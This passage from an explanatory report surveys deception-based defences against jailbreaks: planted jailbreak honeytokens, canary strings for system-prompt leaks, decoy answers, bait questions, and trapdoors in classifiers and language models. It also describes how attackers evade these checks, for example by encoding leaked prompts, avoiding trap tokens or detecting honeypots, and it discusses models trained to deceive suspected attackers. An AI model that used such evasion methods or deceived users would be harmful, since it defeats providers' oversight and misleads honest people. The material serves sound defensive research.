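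|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |

In both cases, the provider misses 98% of the testers. Honeywords detect attackers much more reliably because anyone who cracks the password file has to choose from a list of mostly fake passwords. A jailbreak tester can write an exploit or get one from a friend without ever seeing the planted one.

A hit is still strong evidence when the provider has other reasons for suspicion. In the earlier sequential test, each flagged request added 4.05 to an account's score, and the alarm sounded at 11.46. A hit on the more widely pasted string would add ln(0.02/0.000001), or 9.9, so one more flag on an unrelated request would set off the alarm. A hit on the string that almost nobody pastes innocently would add 14.5 and set off the alarm by itself. An account that never sends the string would lose only 0.02 points,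 because most testers never send it either.

The provider can reduce innocent hits by choosing carefully where to plant honeytokens. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends hiding them among the passwords and configuration files that intruders search after breaking into a system. Few curious people would look there, but most jailbreak testers wouldn't either. Honeytokens on a public forum would attract more people from both groups.

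If someone asks an AI agent to research jailbreaks and it opens the forum page, the planted string becomes part of the model's input, even though the user never typed or saw it. The provider has to check whether the string came from the user or from a web page before counting it as a hit.

### Copying, discovery and ageing

A jailbreak planted on a public site will spread beyond it. Piet and colleagues collected prompts from JailbreakChat, Reddit, Discord and other sources, then published them as a data set. If the data set had included a planted jailbreak, researchers could have sent it to AI models while testing safeguards, and every test would have counted as a hit.

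Using a different string in each place would help the provider trace the copies. *AgentFairBench*, by contrast, puts the same marker in its public files and in a private set of test questions, so a model that reproduces the marker may have trained on the public copy. The marker is proof that the private set leaked only if the model's developer is known to have never had access to the public files.

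Attackers also look for traps. A 2025 survey of honeypots, also titled *SoK*, dates the first documented method of detecting them to 2004. Spammers tested whether a server would really pass on their traffic by using it to connect back to their own machines. AI agents can now do some of this checking. According to *Say Shibboleth*, an agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed what to look for, and in 19% when they didn't. Krebs on Security reports that some thieves automatically check whether a stolen cloud account records prompts, and ignore the account if it does.

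Traps can have some effect even when attackers know about them. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested decoys in program code against an AI agent searching for security flaws. Even when warned that there might be decoys, the agent confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws in code with decoys than in code without them. The warning also led it to find fewer flaws in code without decoys. By analogy, testers who knew that providers planted jailbreaks might waste time checking public prompts or stop using them. Experienced testers would lose little, since they can write their own.

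A tester may also try the planted jailbreak on a downloaded model first. The provider would then get no warning, and the tester would probably discard the fake when it failed. *WiP* describes a similar weakness in files that contact their owner when opened, because they may send nothing if the thief reads them offline.

A planted jailbreak becomes less useful with age because fewer testers try it as newer prompts become popular, while more copies reach data sets and articles. Suppose that after a few years only one tester in 500 tries the string, along with one ordinary user in 100,000. The chance that a hit comes from a tester would then fall from 17% to about 0.2%. The provider should therefore replace planted strings regularly and give old hits less weight. Language models can help produce replacements, as *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) found for fake files, databases and passwords,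 but the provider still has to place them where testers will look.

### Secret strings in system prompts

Companies that build applications on AI models usually give the model hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*. An attacker who extracts them may learn the application's safety rules and plan a more targeted attack. Asking for the system prompt is also a convenient way to test an exploit, because the request looks much less serious than one about weapons.

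To detect extraction of its system prompt, a company can add a random string to the prompt and search every answer for it. Software makers often call the string a "canary word" or "canary token". Yohann's *How Canary Tokens Detect System Prompt Leaks in Real Time* describes a version that creates a new string for each request. Each string contains eight random characters with more than four billion possible combinations, so the model is very unlikely to write it by accident. If the string appears in an answer, the software can record the leak or stop the answer.

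Models often send answers in small pieces, and the string may be split between two of them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), which plants such strings in documents that a model looks up, solves this by searching each new piece together with the previous one. Yohann's sample code also keeps some earlier text, but it shortens the combined text before searching it, so it would miss a string followed by more than ten characters in the same piece.

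Yohann reports no false positives in "thousands of requests". If that means 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Missed leaks are the larger problem. Gakh and Bahsi tested two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, on their 11,000 successful attacks against GPT-3.5. With default settings, Vigil's string check caught none, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any type of attack. The model revealed its instructions but left out the secret string, apparently because it didn't process the string as part of them. Vigil also put symbols around the string that made it look like a programmer's comment, and one of Yohann's two formats is a comment as well.

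Gakh and Bahsi then changed Rebuff's system prompt to tell the model that the string was a secret to include only when someone asked for its instructions. With this change, the check caught 72% of attacks overall and between 41% and 94% depending on the type. It did worst on simple, direct requests. Because the result depends so much on how the model interprets one sentence, a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. The same attacks worked much less often on newer models, about 2% of the time on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Gakh and Bahsi ran the string checks only on GPT-3.5.

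The string also has to appear in recognisable form. A search for the exact string can't find it once the model has encoded it, although Yohann says that detection works even when an attacker asks for a translation or an encoded copy. A model may also paraphrase its instructions and omit the string. Gakh and Bahsi point out that output checks in general miss leaks that the attacker has disguised and can later decode. So a hit is good evidence that the model revealed hidden text, but the absence of a hit is only weak evidence that it didn't.

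*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a system that examines the attacker's questions instead. It first checks each question for an obvious attempt to extract the instructions. It then links similar questions within a session and uses a trained classifier to judge whether they look like extraction or ordinary follow-up. It caught 91% to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate of up to 3.4%. AdvGuard can act before anything leaks, but it doesn't check the answers, so it can't detect whether an attempt succeeded. It also treats each session separately and doesn't cover attackers who divide their questions among several accounts.

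## Decoy answers and trapdoors in models

A provider can also send decoy answers, which make a failed jailbreak look like a success, or train a *trapdoor* into the model. A trapdoor is a deliberate weakness that draws in automated attacks so that the developer can recognise them.

### What a false success costs a tester

Suppose that a share p of candidate jailbreaks really work, and that the provider answers a share d of the others with a convincing decoy instead of a refusal. The chance that an apparent success is real is then

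P(real | looks successful) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If one candidate jailbreak in 100 works and the provider answers 10% of the others with decoys, about 9% of apparent successes are real. The tester then has to check about 11 apparent successes to find one real jailbreak. If the provider replaces every refusal with a decoy, that number rises to 100.

A decoy can also make the tester's next message more revealing. A tester usually rewords the same request after a refusal, but after an apparent success they may ask for missing details or move on to the payload they want. The provider then learns what they are after and sees the exploit a second time.

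Many programs that search for jailbreaks use a language model to judge each reply and stop when it rates one a success, which makes them a natural target for decoy answers. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* describes a system called ProAct that tries to fool this judge. One model writes a reply that sounds like the forbidden material but contains nothing harmful. Another model, standing in for the attacker's judge, checks whether the reply looks detailed and dangerous. If the real judge also rates the reply a success, the program stops with a jailbreak that doesn't work.

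### Bait questions

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes a system that uses decoys to find out what a user wants. It adds a response filter and a bait model to the main model. The filter rewrites any part of an answer that contains steps, quantities or other usable detail, so that the text stays on the subject but nobody could act on it. The bait model, a small Llama 3 model, works out which of 13 sensitive subjects the request concerns and whether it is about, say, making something or spreading it. It then adds a follow-up question.

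In the bookshop example, a customer might ask how detective writers hide a killer's identity. The chatbot could then offer, as bait, to discuss how the colonel's murder was planned. A reader who hasn't finished the novel would probably decline, while someone testing the chatbot would accept.

Wu and colleagues score each bait in two ways. The feasibility score, F, runs from 0 for general information to 1 for instructions that someone could follow. The attractiveness score, A, is 0 if the user's next message clearly follows the bait and 1 if the user ignores it. Low scores are therefore good on both, despite the name "attractiveness". The *honeypot utility score* combines them:

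HUS = 2AF / (A + F)

This formula is a poor guide because it gives a low result when either score is low, so the separate scores are more useful. A nearly harmless bait (F = 0.01) that every attacker ignored (A = 1) would score 0.02. The real system's bait worked, but its averages of 0.075 for F and 0.082 for A give a worse score of 0.08.

In a test with an automated attack that builds up over several turns, the system stopped 98% of attempts, while GPT-4o's own safeguards stopped 20%. But the test included no harmless conversations, so a system that treated every user as an attacker would have scored 100%.

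The missing figure also determines how strongly following a bait suggests that an account is testing the system. Suppose 92% of testers follow the bait. If only 2% of ordinary users do, following it would add ln(0.92/0.02) = 3.8 to an account's score in the sequential test, almost as much as a flag. If half of ordinary users follow it out of curiosity, doing so would add only 0.6.

### Keeping attackers busy

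*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the deception among four AI agents. One delays its replies and keeps them vague. Another writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest the attacker is close to success. A third records the attacker's tactics, and the fourth coordinates the others, increasing the deception as the conversation looks more malicious.

They tested the system on 100 jailbreak conversations of three to ten turns and compared it with four defences that add protective wording to the prompt. AI judges scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), with 2 meaning a misleading reply. The measures were:

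- *attack success rate*, the share of conversations with at least one reply scored 4 or 5;
- *mislead success rate*, the share with at least one reply scored exactly 2;
- *attack resource consumption*, the average number of tokens used in a conversation.

The table adds up the results for the seven types of attack tested. "Best other" is the best result among the four other defences.

| Model | Successful attacks, HoneyTrap | Successful attacks, best other | Misled, HoneyTrap | Misled, best other |
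|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 | 59 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 67 | 30 |

HoneyTrap blocked more attacks than any other defence, but on the two GPT models it led by only two or three conversations. The averages printed in *HoneyTrap* show a larger gap because those for the other defences are higher than these totals.

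The mislead success rate is weak evidence of whether anyone would be fooled, because it is based on a judge's opinion of the reply, and no attacker had to decide whether to believe it. A conversation can also count as both misled and successful if one reply scores 2 and another scores 4.

The resource figures are even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report a 149% improvement in one place and a 19.8-fold increase in another. They compare conversations with the same number of turns, so a higher total means longer messages and doesn't show that attackers kept trying for longer. The provider also has to generate the extra text. HoneyTrap handled 1.8 requests a second, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4 alone.

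*HoneyTrap* also reports a test it calls adaptive, in which each attack was packed into a single elaborate prompt. Between 2% and 17% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model and type of attack. The prompts weren't designed to get past a decoy, so the result doesn't show what would happen once attackers knew about the decoy.

### Training a model to fail uselessly

ProAct and HoneyTrap must recognise an attack before responding with a decoy, and the bait system needs the user's later messages to confirm an attack. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) address attacks that the safeguards miss. They train a model to refuse harmful requests and, if it fails to refuse, to give a useless answer that looks harmful. In one illustration, a request for malware gets instructions that begin with tapping the Ctrl key three times.

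The researchers used an uncensored model to write decoy answers, then had both the decoys and real harmful answers judged. Four standard AI judges called 84% to 95% of the decoys harmful, about the same as for the real answers. A stronger judge, told to look for usable help, found it in 36% of the decoys and 78% of the real answers. Human readers rated the decoys 1.5 out of 4 for usefulness and the real answers 3.4.

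Training makes both kinds of answer less likely, but adds a penalty when the model prefers the real one:

penalty = −log σ(β(s_decoy − s_harmful − m))

The term s is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of an answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the decoy is more likely than the harmful answer by more than the margin m. Otherwise the penalty rises, and the constant β sets how sharply.

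Simko and colleagues added this training to two existing defences. One lowers the probability of harmful text to a set level, and the other, *circuit breaking*, disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. They then ran an attack program that used a judge's scores to learn which prompts worked best. The table shows its success rate before and after the decoy training.

| Model and defence | Answers judged harmful (average of four judges) | Answers judged usable |
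|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, lowered probability | 79% → 60% | 58% → 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 47% → 55% | 13% → 20% |
| Qwen 3 8B, lowered probability | 74% → 53% | 60% → 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B, circuit breaking | 73% → 55% | 44% → 8% |

Decoy training helped in three of the four cases and made the fourth worse. The researchers had chosen the training settings using a different kind of attack, and the strongest setting worked poorly against this one. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about 1.5 points.

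The attack program adapted to the model, but it was guided by the kind of judges that decoys fool. In a harder test, the attacker could alter the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and learn from a large set of genuinely usable answers. Decoy training gave no consistent protection against this attack. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result is more relevant to open models than to a commercial service.

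### Trapdoors in image classifiers

Trapdoors aim at the search itself, such as the series of small changes that makes an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, give this search an easy way to succeed and then watch for anyone who uses it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the wrong answer to protect, such as "speed limit", and add a faint pattern to random training pictures of other signs. In one version the pattern was a square of 6 by 6 pixels, mixed in at 10% strength.
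2. Label all of these pictures "speed limit" and train the classifier on them together with ordinary pictures. It learns that the pattern means "speed limit", which creates a shortcut.
3. Record the trapdoor's *signature*, S, which is the average activity of neurons near the end of the network when the pattern is present.
4. Compare the neuron activity g(x) for each new picture x with the signature, and flag the picture if cos(g(x), S) > φ.

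The developer uses ordinary pictures to set the threshold φ for the false positive rate it wants. With a trapdoor for every possible answer, the method caught at least 94% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88% at 2%. The tests covered six kinds of attack and four tasks, including recognising 1,283 faces. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one percentage point.

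Trapdoors also carried over to copies of the classifier that an attacker trained on its answers. The method caught more than 95% of attacks that the researchers developed on such copies, again at a false positive rate of 5%. Without trapdoors, an attacker who tests privately on a copy leaves the defender very little to detect.

Shan and colleagues proved that an altered picture that resembles the trapdoor closely enough will fool the classifier, but not that attackers will arrive at such a picture. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, built a trapdoor that arguably met the training goals but did not attract attacks. They proposed shaping the model's response to inputs around the trapdoor so that an attacker's small improvements lead towards it from every side.

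Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of the basic trapdoor defence to zero. Shan and colleagues responded by testing several trapdoors for each answer and a signature based on randomly selected neurons. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported getting past a version with random neurons, and the defence's designers confirmed the result.

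### Trapdoors in text classifiers

A *universal trigger*, which resembles a universal jailbreak, is a fixed phrase that makes a text classifier misread almost any text containing it. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) reports that two added words cut the accuracy of a film-review classifier to below 2%.

The DARCY defence plants its own trigger words in a classifier. For example, it adds "queen gambit" to negative reviews, labels them positive and trains the classifier on them. An attacker looking for a phrase that makes reviews look positive should then find "queen gambit" or something close to it. A second network learns to recognise the effect of these words inside the classifier, so it can catch variants that a search for the exact phrase would miss.

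DARCY separated attacks from ordinary text almost perfectly in most tests when attackers didn't know about the trapdoors. When attackers avoided the most obvious trigger words, one trapdoor per answer usually caught about half the attacks or fewer. Five trapdoors per answer caught between 85% and 100% of these attacks, with false positive rates from 0.1% to 9.3%.

Le and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the model had trapdoors and built an imitation of the detector to avoid them. Detection fell almost to zero with one trapdoor per answer but stayed above 98% with ten or more. When the attacker had the real detector, detection dropped sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors.

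Safety classifiers are also text classifiers, so a provider could try the same approach on them and keep the detector private. However, the searches that Le and colleagues tested used the classifier's internals. An attacker who sees only whether a request was blocked might not be led to a trapdoor.

### Trap tokens in language models

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, adapt the idea to language models. They target programs that add a string of tokens, often meaningless, to the end of a harmful question and keep changing the string until the model complies. They pick 100 tokens that people rarely write and train the model so that the programs' search drifts towards those tokens.

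Let L(S) measure how unlikely the model is to begin a harmful answer after the added string S. The attacker wants to make L as low as possible. If S′ is the same string with one token replaced by a trap token, two of Snare's training penalties are

max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ) and max(0, η − L(S′))

The first penalty disappears once the trap token lowers L by at least γ, so adding the token looks like progress. The second keeps L(S′) above η, so the harmful answer should remain unlikely. The third makes trap tokens stand out in the calculations that many search programs use to choose their next change. The fourth trains the model to give a harmless answer without refusing when a trap token is present. Programs that stop once a response lacks a phrase such as "I'm sorry" then count that answer as a success. One of them, AutoDAN, had a false success rate of at least 96% on all three models in the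 test.

To trace an attack, Snare calculates the share of a prompt's tokens that are trap tokens:

Φ = trap tokens in the prompt / all tokens in the prompt

It marks the prompt if Φ is above a threshold based on ordinary text. A 40-token prompt with one trap token would score 0.025.

In 1,500 attempts with five search methods, Snare cut the average success rate from 53% to 8%. It traced 109 of the 124 successful jailbreaks, so 1% of all attempts succeeded without being traced. However, 91 of the traced jailbreaks came from one method, and Snare traced only 18 of the 33 from the other four.

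The false positive rate was 0.23% on two models and 4.95% on the third, where Snare had to match text instead of whole tokens. On a service with a million ordinary requests a day, those rates would produce about 2,300 and 49,500 false traces a day. Snare adds almost no memory use or delay when the model is running, but the third model's accuracy on one standard knowledge test fell from 54.6% to 50.4%.

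Du and colleagues gave one search method, GCG, a list of all the trap tokens to avoid. It still never succeeded, even with up to 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500. But only 1% of its prompts contained a trap token, so an attacker with the list would be almost impossible to trace. The test covered one model, on which GCG had worked only 28% of the time without a defence. They did not test the list with another method that had worked 94% of the time on the same model.

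Tracing also works only for attacks that add such strings. Snare lowered the success rate of three other kinds of attack, including jailbreaks written by people, but those prompts wouldn't normally contain trap tokens. The attackers in Talos's recovered logs mostly claimed to have permission, so Snare would have traced few of them.

Trap tokens might be more useful for catching jailbreaks that attackers develop on downloaded models. If the developer of an open model trained traps into it, strings developed on that model could still contain the trap tokens when attackers used them against a commercial service. Du and colleagues found that strings from two of their three protected models worked about as well on other models as they had before protection, and remained traceable. An attacker could avoid this by choosing an open model without traps.

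### When attackers check the answers

A patient attacker can check a decoy answer against other sources or start with a question whose answer they already know, in which case a false answer would immediately expose the decoy. The provider could answer mild payloads correctly, where the information is harmless, and save decoys for serious ones. The attacker would then have good reason to trust the exploit and might send the payload they really care about, but the provider would still have to recognise it.

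Novices have the most trouble checking an answer, while an expert may notice a wrong step at once. Decoys therefore work better against non-experts seeking help with weapons, the threat that worries developers most, than against professional hackers, who can run code to see whether it works.

No test of decoy answers used people who both knew about the decoys and had time to check them. Researchers did test trapdoors against attackers who knew about them, and that knowledge usually made detection much worse. A provider should therefore assume that a decoy will work less well once attackers expect it.

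### The risks of deceiving suspected attackers

A decoy can itself be dangerous. Simko and colleagues asked for useless answers, but their stronger judge still found usable help in more than a third of them. Even an average feasibility score as low as the 0.075 that Wu and colleagues report could mean that about one in 13 replies contained complete instructions and the rest were harmless. False instructions can also hurt people, since someone who mixes the wrong chemicals may injure themselves or their neighbours. A provider can reduce these risks by keeping decoys vague, though vague answers are easier to recognise as decoys, or by having a model without the dangerous knowledge write them.

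Honest users may also get decoys. In the earlier example of a provider with ten million accounts, checking whether flagged requests were related still left 71 legitimate users flagged alongside 85 testers. Sending decoys to all of them would deceive nearly as many honest people as attackers. A toxicologist who received a decoy could act on the false answer, whereas a refusal would at least prompt them to look elsewhere.

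HoneyTrap's own example shows how easily the system could mislead an honest user. A conversation starts with politicians' accountability and moves on to substance abuse among leaders. The third message asks whether people should learn from leaders whose impairments affected major decisions, and by then the system puts the probability of malice at 55%. A history student might ask the same question. Li and colleagues also tested ordinary conversations, where the models' average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.4, but these averages don't show how many honest users received a misleading reply.

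Decoys would also interfere with outside safety testing. Since standard judges classify most decoys as harmful, researchers who use those judges would count decoys as successful jailbreaks and report the model as less safe than it is. People who report jailbreaks for a reward might submit ones that don't work. The provider could turn decoys off for approved testers, but independent researchers would still see them.

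A developer that promises users an honest model has to decide whether the promise covers people it suspects of jailbreak testing. Anthropic caused an outcry with safeguards that secretly weakened answers to AI-development requests, even though the safeguards didn't add false information. A developer can limit help without deceiving anyone by passing a request to a weaker model and telling the user.

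It also matters where the deception takes place. Wu and colleagues put it in a separate bait model and a filter, which a provider could switch off without retraining the main model. Simko and colleagues train the main model itself to prefer decoys, but only over real harmful answers. They warn that encouraging a model to fool judges could lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. Their models mostly scored slightly higher after training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers ordinary questions truthfully. But this test doesn't show how a model would treat an honest user it mistook for an attacker.

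A provider could announce that it may mislead accounts when it has strong evidence of abuse. This would be more open, and it could make testers doubt even their real successes. But people with legitimate questions about poisons or software flaws would also have reason to doubt correct answers. A bait question that contains nothing false avoids most of this problem, since an honest user loses only the time it takes to reply.
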